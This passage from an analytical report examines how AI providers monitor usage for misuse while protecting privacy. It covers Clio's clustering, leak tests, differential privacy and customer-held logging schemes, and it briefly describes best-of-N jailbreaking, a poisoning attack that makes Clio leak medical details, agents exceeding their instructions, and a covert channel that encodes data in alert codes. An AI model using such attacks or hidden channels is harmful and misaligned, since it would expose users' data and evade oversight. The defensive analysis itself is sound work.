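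Tamkin and colleagues measured the privacy protection by following 5,000 conversations through these steps. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, and about 1.5% still did after the first summary. Almost every final group description scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. The model that assigned the scores was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples. Anthropic's definition of private information includes anything that identifies a particular organisation, so it covers some business secrets that Privacy Filter ignores.

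Clio is also fairly accurate. On about 19,500 invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, it assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects.

The system has been useful for safety. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but authorised staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

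Clio also revealed false positives from Anthropic's classifiers, which had been flagging harmless job applications, statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and programming questions related to security. Grouping conversations may help the hospital group most by exposing such errors. If a provider learns that its classifier wrongly flags security work and corrects the problem, the analyst's session may never reach a human reviewer.

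However, Anthropic switches off some of the protections when it uses Clio for safety. It drops the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. This is reasonable, because a minimum group size would hide a lone attacker, and only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. But the reassuring privacy scores come from the ordinary version. A customer whose provider promises "privacy-preserving analysis" should ask which protections still apply during a safety investigation.

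### Testing whether summaries leak

One way to test a grouping system is to plant secrets in the conversations and look for them in the published summaries. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 invented conversations, each with a 60% chance of containing a marked secret, called a canary, such as a made-up email address or phone number.

Mehta first used a deliberately risky method that illustrated each group with quotations from its conversations. Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. He then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. Nothing leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

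The first result is a good argument against quoting conversations in reports, even internal ones. The second is weaker because the filter was designed in advance to recognize the canaries. A real secret might be a phrase like "the fourteen fertility clinics", which no such filter would catch. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so the test would have missed a reworded secret. Requiring at least 25 conversations doesn't ensure that they come from 25 people, since the hospital group's deal team could easily produce that many in a week.

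Attackers can also cause leaks deliberately. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to manipulate its models. They targeted invented medical chats and assumed that the attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom. The published summaries revealed the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy audit missed major leaks.

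Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described possible fixes, including better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, it let some outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who could both add conversations and read the results. They seem right that this gap matters more once Anthropic publishes summaries. The attack is much less useful against summaries that only a provider's safety team can see.

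### Adding noise for a mathematical guarantee

Clio relies on models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google researchers that replaces part of that reliance with a mathematical limit on what the published summaries can reveal about any one conversation. The limit comes from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results.

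Imagine two collections of conversations that are identical except that one includes the analyst's session. A program is differentially private if it is almost as likely to produce any given result from one collection as from the other. Someone who reads the result then can't tell with confidence whether the session was there. Formally, a program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and for any set of possible results E:

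Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result. Including the analyst's session can make a result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which designers usually set far below 1 divided by the number of conversations.

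Urania starts like Clio, by summarising conversations and converting the summaries into numbers. It then adds noise at several points:

- It adds noise when it calculates the centres of the groups.
- It adds noise to the number of conversations in each group, and drops groups that seem too small.
- For each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the count for each keyword and keeps the most common ones. In the main tests, it also built the keyword list itself with added noise.

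At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise changes each keyword's count by about five on average. A keyword from 40 conversations would probably survive this, but one from a single conversation would be obscured by the noise. Another model then writes the group's description from the surviving keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so its output can't weaken the guarantee even if an attacker has planted text to manipulate it.

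This protection makes the summaries much less useful. The table shows how many topics from an ordinary, Clio-like system also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total ε is the sum of the ε values for each source of noise.

| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The descriptions also became vague. Urania labeled a request to convert the last character of a file into another number format "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". It labeled a question about whether the assistant spoke Russian "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in most comparisons, but when it scored each kind separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

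Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. With ε at 5, including one conversation could in theory make a result 148 times as likely. With ε at 17, the limit is about 24 million times, which is almost no guarantee. Actual protection may be better than these worst cases. Liu and colleagues ran a simple test, with ε at 21, of how well a detector could identify whether a sensitive conversation had been included. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.58 for the system without noise. They note that a more carefully designed attack might do better.

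For a business customer, the bigger weakness is that the guarantee covers one conversation at a time. If the hospital group's staff discuss the acquisition in 200 conversations, the combined limit uses 200 times ε, which is no limit in practice. Liu and colleagues leave for future work a guarantee that covers everything a single user writes. A company would need even more, since its secrets are spread across many employees' conversations.

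### Why a suspicious group can't settle a case

Suppose a provider's system groups 400 conversations under the description "Use security reports to break into unpatched servers". Most come from security firms testing their clients' systems, one from the analyst, and three from a thief using a stolen key. The description may be accurate for all of them, but the provider can't tell from it who had permission.

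It may not even be accurate for all of them. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's groups by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there. At that rate, about 12 of these 400 would be in the wrong group, and a provider that suspended every account in the group would punish some customers for work they hadn't done. Anthropic doesn't take automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups as leads, and acknowledge that Clio can't determine a user's intent and isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

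Showing the reviewer only a summary of the analyst's session might not help either. Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where Claude tended to keep the more harmful requests and leave out others. In the analyst's case, it might keep the break-in commands and leave out the acquisition that explains them.

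Grouping can still reduce how many conversations people need to open. If dozens of new accounts in the group use the same unusual wording, the provider has a reason to investigate those accounts first and leave the security firms alone. Differential privacy would prevent this, because publishing a link between a group and its accounts would break its privacy guarantee. To act on a lead, the provider would have to go back to the original records.

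## Keeping the records and the review with the customer

For much of 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed about who should keep those original records. Anthropic and OpenAI have since each proposed systems in which the customer can hold the records and investigates the alerts, while the provider's software does the searching.

### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June, when it released Fable 5. The rule applied to businesses that had been using Claude without retention, either directly or through a cloud host. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic gave "best-of-N" jailbreaking as an example of what it hoped to catch. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safety rules. If a system discards each request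 after checking it, it can't detect that hundreds of them were nearly identical.

InfoQ reported that the Amazon Bedrock setting that sent data to Anthropic went live in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. AWS logged changes to the setting under a separate name, so a company that watched only its usual Bedrock logs would have missed an engineer switching it on. Hospitals that had a HIPAA agreement with AWS had to find out whether they now needed another with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock had lost its main selling point, which was being a neutral party between companies and model makers.

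On 10 June, Babu's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Microsoft sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so its caution probably made other companies' lawyers more cautious too.

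Two days later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government didn't explain its security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, a method it described as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The statement mentions retention only in Anthropic's defence, as a way to study and fix jailbreaks, and nothing in it suggests that the retention rule or customers' complaints about it led to the suspension.

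Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The retention rule remained in force. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes a consultant whose company works closely with Anthropic and who described an "almost allergic reaction" among businesses. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that AI labs could absorb their know-how. Both firms sell AI products of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on enterprise data. Still, some customers began to consider open models, which they can download and run on machines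 they control. This removes the outside reviewer, but the customer has to run the model and watch for misuse itself, and may have to give up the most capable models.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, presenting it as a way to keep offering zero retention. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and promised eligible customers that they could use Fable without retention until EFS was ready. More than 100 customers had helped with the design, including eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their wishes may not match those of a small clinic. The rollout began as a public beta on 23 November, according to Europa Press'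 *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026).

### How Anthropic's version works

If the hospital group used EFS, the analyst's session would go through these steps:

1. Live classifiers check each request on its own, as they do under ordinary zero retention, and Claude answers.
2. The prompt and the reply go into storage in the group's own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, where the group can encrypt them with its own key. They have to stay there for 30 days. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud host keeps a copy after the transfer.
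3. Automated systems read a rolling window of the stored traffic. They look for patterns across sessions, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of a stolen key, or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions.
4. If the systems find such a pattern, they create an alert record, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or responses. The group's security team can collect it from storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts.
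5. The group's own staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

In the analyst's case, a call from the security team would settle the matter, and nobody outside the group would have read the emails about the deal.

Anthropic runs the monitoring for customers who buy the model directly. On Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud host runs it and the data stays within the host's systems. A group that buys the model this way has to trust AWS or Google instead of Anthropic.

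Anthropic promised in September that flags would go directly to the customer, but it didn't say whether it would also count them or know which customers they concerned. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may well keep some record of these flags too.

None of these protections is on by default. A company has to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. An approved company then chooses separately whether to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's API documentation describes "Anthropic Human Review" as something that can be off, which implies that it can also be on. If the hospital group only set up a storage bucket, Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to read flagged sessions. The group should check each of the three choices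 and keep a dated record of the result.

According to Pogorelec, the beta covers Claude's API and the versions sold through AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The Claude app for businesses isn't on that list, although Anthropic has promised to support it. If the analyst had used the app, ordinary retention would still apply. AWS still describes customer-controlled storage and keys on Bedrock as planned features of the programme, so a bank that relies on them should test them before its temporary exemption ends on 31 December.

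With EFS on, Anthropic's batch service rejects new jobs and its hosted agent service won't run, which an engineer will notice at once. But the API doesn't necessarily block other features that fall outside the arrangement, such as the newer versions of Claude's web search. Those versions run code to filter the results, and Anthropic can keep data from its code-execution service for up to 30 days. A developer who added web search to the hospital group's assistant could start storing data with Anthropic without seeing an error. To prevent this, the developer has to turn the filtering off.

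The documentation includes a two-year exception to zero retention for flagged sessions, which could undo much of the benefit. If the exception applied to EFS, Anthropic could keep exactly the conversations that customers most want to protect, contradicting Pogorelec's account that it keeps no copies. The passage may be left over from the older agreements, or it may refer to flags from the live classifiers, but the group should get written confirmation of whether the exception applies to EFS before it sends anything confidential.

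Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is. If the window is 30 days, an attacker who asks one question every five weeks will never have two questions in it. If it is much shorter, customers have to store conversations that the monitoring no longer covers.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud host to store, read and transfer the data. Suppose the hospital group's 20,000 conversations a day average 0.1 megabytes each (an invented figure). Thirty days of records would take up 60 gigabytes, which typically costs a few dollars a month to store. If the monitoring reread all thirty days of records every day, it would read 1,800 gigabytes a month. The group could then pay more to move the data than to store it, and the staff who investigate the alerts would probably cost far more than either.

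### How OpenAI's version works

As OpenAI describes Private Safety Processing, customers with zero retention keep the records on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the records itself, encrypted with a key the customer controls.

The main difference from EFS is that OpenAI also learns of each alert. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

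| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with the customer's key |
| Who gets the alert | The customer | The customer in full, and OpenAI in brief |
| Who acts on it | The customer; Anthropic's role is not stated | The customer and OpenAI |
| Who pays for storage | The customer | Not stated |
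| Status in early December | Public beta for eligible customers | Preview, with no sign of a public rollout |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made in August. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced EFS and promised to send its flags to the customer, which went further than OpenAI's position, at least on paper.

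OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither seems to have appeared publicly by early December, though OpenAI may have shared the paper with customers or begun the rollout privately with a few of them. Its API terms do include an encrypted storage mode, Private Retention, that resembles the second storage option. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details weren't public and that the system wouldn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans. A company choosing between the two providers today would be comparing a system in beta with one that has only been announced publicly.

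### How much an alert can give away

If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, the most an alert can reveal depends on how many of each there are. OpenAI hasn't said, but 8 categories and 4 levels of severity would allow 8 × 4 = 32 different alerts. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 32 possibilities, and each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the content of an alert would carry at most 5 bits. A 300-word email, stored in the usual way, takes up about 14,000 bits.

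Five bits are too few to hold a sentence from the lawyers' memo, while a free-text summary of the same session could include the target's name, the price and the date of the announcement. Customers should therefore prefer a provider that receives a fixed code to one that receives a description, even if the system has careful instructions to leave out private details.

The limit applies to each alert, so several alerts can reveal more. If the 32 possible alerts are numbered from 0 to 31, a dishonest programmer could make the monitoring software send alert 6 and then alert 20 whenever it found a price of €212 million, because 6 × 32 + 20 = 212. Two alerts can encode any whole number up to 1,023. A cap on the number of alerts per day would slow this down, but the customer also needs some way to check what the software does.

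Even an honest alert can be damaging, because OpenAI knows which account it came from and when. If a vaccine company has told investors that it doesn't work with dangerous pathogens, a severe alert in the biology category would be sensitive even if it was a mistake.

### Proving that no employee can read the records

Both companies promise that only software will read the stored conversations, but their employees write and run that software. Suppose an engineer at a provider wants to know what the hospital group will pay for the clinics. The engineer doesn't have the group's key, but the monitoring program has to decrypt the text to scan it. Anyone who could add a line of code that copies the decrypted text to a file could read the analyst's emails.

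Confidential computing makes this much harder. In a typical design, it would work like this:

1. Isolated hardware: the processor runs the monitoring program in a protected part of its memory and encrypts everything there with a key that never leaves the chip. Someone with full control of the machine would see only scrambled data.
2. A signed measurement: as the program loads, the hardware calculates a long number from its code. Changing a single character of the code produces a completely different number. The chip then signs this measurement with a secret that its manufacturer built in, so that nobody else can forge it. Checking the signature from another machine is called remote attestation.
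3. Key release: the hospital group's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of programs that the group has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected program can open.
4. Scanning: the program decrypts the conversations, looks for misuse and sends out an alert. When it stops, its copy of the key disappears.

If the engineer added the extra line, the measurement would change and the group's key service would not release the key. An ordinary customer-managed key doesn't protect against this, because it unlocks the data for whatever program the provider is running.

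The measurement shows which program is running, but not whether the program deserves approval. An independent reviewer has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. A security firm could do this once for hundreds of customers. If the program contains an AI model, reading the code won't reveal everything the model might do, but the code around the model can restrict its output to the 32 permitted alerts.

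The method also requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine, which the company running the data centre has. The main AI model must also process the prompt, so if it runs on ordinary servers, an engineer could try to copy the text there, however well the monitoring program is protected.

Neither company mentioned confidential computing when it announced its system. Anthropic describes storage and keys that the customer controls, along with the customer's own access policies and audit logs. OpenAI says its safeguard is that its staff have no copy of the keys. OpenAI is studying confidential computing, however. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses using it with remote attestation for safety checks, and names appeals, incidents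 and software updates among the challenges. The talk describes this as an open area of exploration and does not claim that customers can use it now.

For now, customers have to rely on contracts and audits for the promise that nobody reads their records. An EFS customer's audit log could show when the monitoring system opened the storage bucket, but not what the system did with the text. Gogia thinks that detecting misuse from limited signals is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the difficult part. He seems right, since neither company has yet offered outsiders a way to check.

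### When the customer is the problem, or has nobody to look

Sending an alert to the customer doesn't help if the customer is the attacker. Suppose a ransomware gang sets up a consulting firm and Anthropic approves it for EFS. A Safety Case would show the gang that it had been flagged, and might help it avoid being flagged again. Anthropic's eligibility check should keep out most such firms, and the live classifiers can still block individual requests. But Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer repeatedly ignores serious flags.

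OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI learns enough to suspend the account. But it will sometimes suspend an innocent customer based on five bits of information. The best arrangement probably depends on the category. If a key is stolen or an agent runs out of control, the customer usually wants to stop the problem as much as the provider does, so alerting the customer is enough. If someone is working on a biological weapon, the provider should at least learn the category and the severity, since the harm would fall on people who have no contract with either company.

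A dishonest customer could also delete or alter the records in its own storage, or withdraw the key so that the monitoring can't read anything. Providers could sign each record so that any change would be obvious, and refuse further requests while the monitoring is cut off. Neither company said in its announcement whether it does this. A dishonest administrator at an honest company is probably more common than a dishonest company. The hospital group can guard against this by using storage that nobody can erase for 30 days and putting a different department in charge of it.

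The strongest case for these systems is detecting the use of stolen credentials. The stored records would show a change in the pattern of requests, and the alert would go straight to people who can check who was working at the time.

However, keeping records with the customer creates a new risk of theft. Thirty days of records at the hospital group would cover 600,000 conversations, most of which would not be stored under true zero retention. A thief with only an API key shouldn't be able to open the storage, but one with an administrator's cloud password might, and might also be able to delete the alerts. The group should keep the records in a separate cloud account with its own logins, and send the alerts somewhere that this account's administrators can't reach.

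An attacker with keys from five companies is harder to catch because the records would be in five separate stores. Neither announcement says whether the monitoring can compare records across customers. If one key works on Bedrock and another works directly with Anthropic, two companies run the monitoring, and each might see only a few odd requests. Hosts and providers could share limited clues, such as the network address behind a confirmed theft, without sharing conversations.

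Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, but some have no security team. At the invented error rates used earlier (0.1% of innocent conversations flagged, and 2% of those flags surviving a second check), the hospital group would get about three false alerts a week, enough for a small team to stay practiced at handling them. A clinic with 50 conversations a day would get one about every three years. By the time a real alert arrived, the employee who set up the system might have left, and the alert might go to an inbox that nobody reads.

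The clinic could pay an outside security firm to watch for alerts, but then that firm's employees would be the strangers reading its patients' records. Gogia argues that zero retention has only moved the burden of investigation. For a clinic that can't investigate alerts itself, a provider's trained and closely supervised reviewers may be the safer choice, if data-protection law allows them to read the records. If it doesn't, the clinic should keep patient records off the models that need this monitoring.

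### Appeals and software updates

Suppose OpenAI's system sends a severe "cyber misuse" alert about the analyst's session and OpenAI suspends the hospital group. With the full alert and its own records, the group can find the session within minutes and see that the commands came from an authorised security test. But OpenAI can't see any of this, and a real attacker would also claim to be running an authorised test.

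To prove its innocence, the group could send OpenAI the email in which the clinic chain's IT director agrees to the test, but that email also contains the price. If the system had signed each part of the record separately, the group could send only the sentence about the test, and OpenAI could confirm that it came from the original session. OpenAI still couldn't confirm that the email was genuine, so it might also need to call the clinic chain.

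The group could also let a larger, slower model examine the whole session under the same restrictions as the first model and return only "uphold" or "withdraw". This would correct some mistakes without showing the documents to anyone, though the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Neither company has announced such a process. Until one does, a customer should ask for a phone call before any suspension that isn't urgent, since a hospital, for example, can't wait a week for an appeal to restore its assistant.

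Software updates are a problem because misuse changes quickly. If a new jailbreak spreads on a Friday evening, the provider might update its monitoring within an hour. Under confidential computing, the update changes the program's measurement, so a bank's key service rejects the new version until the bank approves it. If the committee that approves such changes doesn't meet until Tuesday, the bank has to rely on the old version for four days.

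The bank could instead accept any program the provider has signed, but then the measurement would no longer protect the bank from the provider, who could sign a version that copies conversations. A public log of every version, which the provider could add to but not delete from, would help. The provider could no longer secretly give one customer a special version, and outside experts could examine each release, even if a few days late.

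Splitting the program in two would also help. A small outer part would hold the key and release only one of the 32 alerts at a time, up to a daily limit. It would rarely change, so customers could examine each new version carefully. The inner part, which determines what counts as misuse, could change every day without approval. A bad update could cause false alarms or miss an attack, but it could leak only a few bits at a time.

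Without confidential computing, customers can't detect such changes. A provider could start by monitoring for cyberattacks and stolen keys, and later add a check for customers who use its model's answers to train a competing model. The customer's storage logs would look the same before and after. The contract should therefore list what the provider may monitor for and require notice before it adds anything.

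### Whether this still counts as zero retention

Willing quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. MindStudio, which sells AI software, disagrees and calls the arrangement closer to "zero data custody", because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the records. The Stack similarly points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

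Thieves and courts can still reach the records in the customer's bucket. The provider could also face legal demands because it has permission to read them. In June, Farris worried that US authorities could reach European companies' data once Anthropic held it. Under EFS, Anthropic holds no copy, but lawyers could still argue about whether it controls records that its software can open.

The providers reply, and Gogia agrees, that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. The customer chooses where that memory is kept, can hold the key, and can see when the software opens the records. This is a good defence of the design, at least for models capable enough to help with serious attacks, but it doesn't justify the claim that the privacy is the same. "Zero retention by the provider" would be more accurate, and a company that leaves out "by the provider" when describing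 the service to its own clients could mislead them.

For the hospital group, EFS is clearly better than the June rule. The 240,000 conversations with patient data stored at any time would be in the group's own cloud account instead of with the provider, and the group's own staff would investigate the flags. The group would not need to find a legal basis for a stranger at the provider to read the conversations. But it would still store all of them so that software could search them for hackers. It makes more sense to use EFS for the software projects and the acquisition, and leave the discharge letters on the less capable model.

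## Running the review inside the company

When the alert about the analyst's session goes to the hospital group, the group's own security staff read the session. According to Help Net Security, business customers objected only to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Internal review keeps the purchase price and the patients' claims inside the group. But employees may prefer an outside reviewer, because an internal one works for the same employer as the analyst and may know the analyst's manager.

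In-house review usually protects clients' secrets better than outside review, but it can expose employees more. If the analyst had also asked the assistant how much notice to give before resigning, a reviewer in California would have no reason to care, but a colleague reviewing the conversation might tell others. The group therefore needs rules on when its staff may open a conversation and what they may do with it afterwards.

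### When an employer may read messages

In July 2007, a Romanian company recorded everything its employee Bogdan Bărbulescu sent through a Yahoo Messenger account, which he had set up at its request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed the ban. After he told the company he had used the account only for work, it showed him 45 pages of messages to his fiancée and his brother, some of them intimate, and then dismissed him.

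In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. His employer's ban on personal use did not remove that protection, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company warned him, before it started recording, that it might read his messages. One of them had also accepted general worries about damaged computers and leaked trade secrets as reasons for the monitoring, although nothing suggested that he had created either risk.

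The Court listed six factors for national courts to weigh:

| Factor | What it means for a flagged AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Clear warning in advance | Employees know that a person may read the text, not only that software scans it |
| Extent of the monitoring | One reviewer reading one passage is much less intrusive than a team reading a month of chats |
| Reasons | A specific alert counts for more than a general fear of hackers |
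| Less intrusive methods | The company first tries a phone call or a check of the login records |
| Consequences, and use for the stated aim | An alert about a stolen key doesn't end in a warning for wasting time |
| Safeguards | Nobody can open the text unless the employee has had notice of that possibility |

The hospital group has better reasons for monitoring than the Romanian company had, because an alert points to a particular session. But its monitoring is more extensive. The company recorded one man for nine days, while EFS requires the group to store all its employees' conversations with the model for 30 days. The group can partly make up for this by ensuring that people read almost none of what it stores.

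The Court also criticised the Romanian courts for never establishing when the company had opened the messages. If the company had already read them when it asked Bărbulescu for an explanation, the question was close to a trap. The group should therefore record exactly when a reviewer opens a conversation and, where it is safe, ask the employee for an explanation first.

### What to tell employees

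A missing notice can make the whole review unlawful. Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026) reports a ruling by Germany's Federal Administrative Court that a company can rely on legitimate interests only if it has properly informed people of those interests. In the United States, states including New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify employees of electronic monitoring.

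A notice for the group's staff might read:

> We keep your conversations with the assistant for 30 days. Software checks them for signs of cyberattacks, stolen passwords, weapons work and AI agents that exceed their instructions. If it raises an alert, a trained member of the security team may read part of the conversation, usually after asking you about it. Your manager can't see it. We don't use alerts to check how hard you work. You can ask what we read and challenge any decision we make.

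The group should include the sentences about managers and hard work only if it will keep to them. It should also explain the system in person. The UK Government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring, recommends adding short summaries and team briefings to the privacy notice, which few employees are likely to read closely.

### Works councils, unions and regulators

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council to represent them must do more than give notice. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before the employer introduces technology that monitors staff. According to the CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), this covers any system capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, even if the employer promises not to look at the data. A system that stores conversations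 for thirty days clearly qualifies.

An employer that ignores the council risks losing the use of the system. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that the council can ask a labour court to stop a rollout, or to suspend a tool already in use until the two sides have completed the process. The council can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. The law firm GÖRG warns in *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) that negotiations over IT systems typically take months. A German bank that uses Fable through Amazon's temporary exemption and hasn't started talking to its council will probably have no agreement when the exemption ends on 31 December. It would be safer for the bank to stop using the model in January than to switch on the monitoring without an agreement.

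A Hamburg labour court has ruled that an employer needed no such agreement for ChatGPT. According to HR Policy Global (2024), the conditions were that employees used private accounts and that the employer neither monitored their traffic nor had a contract with OpenAI for log data. Parts of the ruling would probably have gone differently if staff had been required to use the employer's account, according to LexBlog. The ruling gives companies a bad incentive, because they can avoid months of negotiation by letting employees put confidential work into accounts with no business contract.

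A regional labour court in Hesse decided that a works council can't force an employer to negotiate over data protection as such, according to GÖRG and Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*. But if an employer refuses to discuss deletion dates, the council may still withhold its agreement to the system. Covington expects works councils' rights to change because Germany's governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI faster.

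Italy requires an agreement with unions or an official authorisation before an employer uses tools that can monitor staff remotely. Erboli (2026) reports in *Italy's data protection authority expands employee rights over corporate email accounts* that in March the regulator applied this rule to email backups and browsing logs. The regulator also found that keeping emails for five years and browsing logs for twelve months was excessive. AI conversation logs reveal at least as much about an employee as browsing logs do, so an Italian employer should assume the same rule covers them.

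The regulator fined that employer €50,000 for refusing to give a former employee the full contents of his work email account. The regulator treated every message in the account as his personal data, including purely business ones. If regulators took the same view of AI accounts, the analyst could leave the hospital group and request a copy of every stored conversation, including those about the acquisition. The group could withhold only what it could show was a trade secret. Deleting conversations after 30 days would reduce the number that such a request covers.

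The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* gives the example of an employer that finds a few remote workers starting late and responds by letting senior managers see webcam images. The ICO considers this likely to be unlawful. By the same reasoning, one stolen key at the hospital group would not justify reading the conversations of everyone in the department.

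The UK may go further. According to Margolis and Drury (2026), the government consulted on options that include a statutory code of practice, a duty on employers to negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring, and non-binding guidance. The consultation closed on 30 September.

### How Microsoft Purview masks names

A company can let reviewers read what an employee wrote without showing them the writer's name. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, which looks for signs that employees are leaking data or breaking security rules, shows investigators a made-up code in place of each name by default. In Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*, for example, Grace Taylor becomes "AnonIS8-988".

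Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that investigators would also be able to read employees' AI prompts and the replies when these are linked to a sign of risk. Names stay masked unless an authorised person separately reveals them. *Microsoft Purview*, a report by the German technology news site heise, compared unmasking people while preserving their privacy to a square circle. It presented unmasking as the new power, but Microsoft's notice describes the new power as access to the messages.

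Another reason to be sceptical of masking is that a prompt, like other masked text, often reveals who wrote it. Masking is most useful at the start of a case, when a reviewer might otherwise treat a senior surgeon more gently than a porter. It is much less useful once the reviewer has read a page of the surgeon's work.

Purview also divides the work between roles. Microsoft says in its privacy guide that people who write detection rules can't open cases, and people who investigate cases can't write rules. This makes it harder for an investigator to design a rule that catches a particular colleague. An administrator can weaken the division by letting investigators adjust alert thresholds, so a company that wants the protection should leave that option off.

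Microsoft turned the new feature on by default and told administrators they didn't need to do anything. That advice could be wrong for a German employer whose agreement with its works council doesn't mention reading AI conversations. Employers should have someone check each such notice against what they have promised their staff.

### From the alert to deletion

The procedure below would work for a customer-held system such as EFS, where the alert contains no text from the conversation. Different people should do steps 2 and 3 so that no reviewer can approve their own access.

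| Step | Who is responsible | The choice | The usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the alert | Security reviewer on duty | Act now, or put it in the queue | It goes to an inbox that nobody watches |
| 2. Check the metadata | The same reviewer | Close the case, ask the employee, or request access | The reviewer skips this because reading the text seems quicker |
| 3. Approve access | Privacy or compliance manager | Which passage, for what reason, for how long | The manager approves everything |
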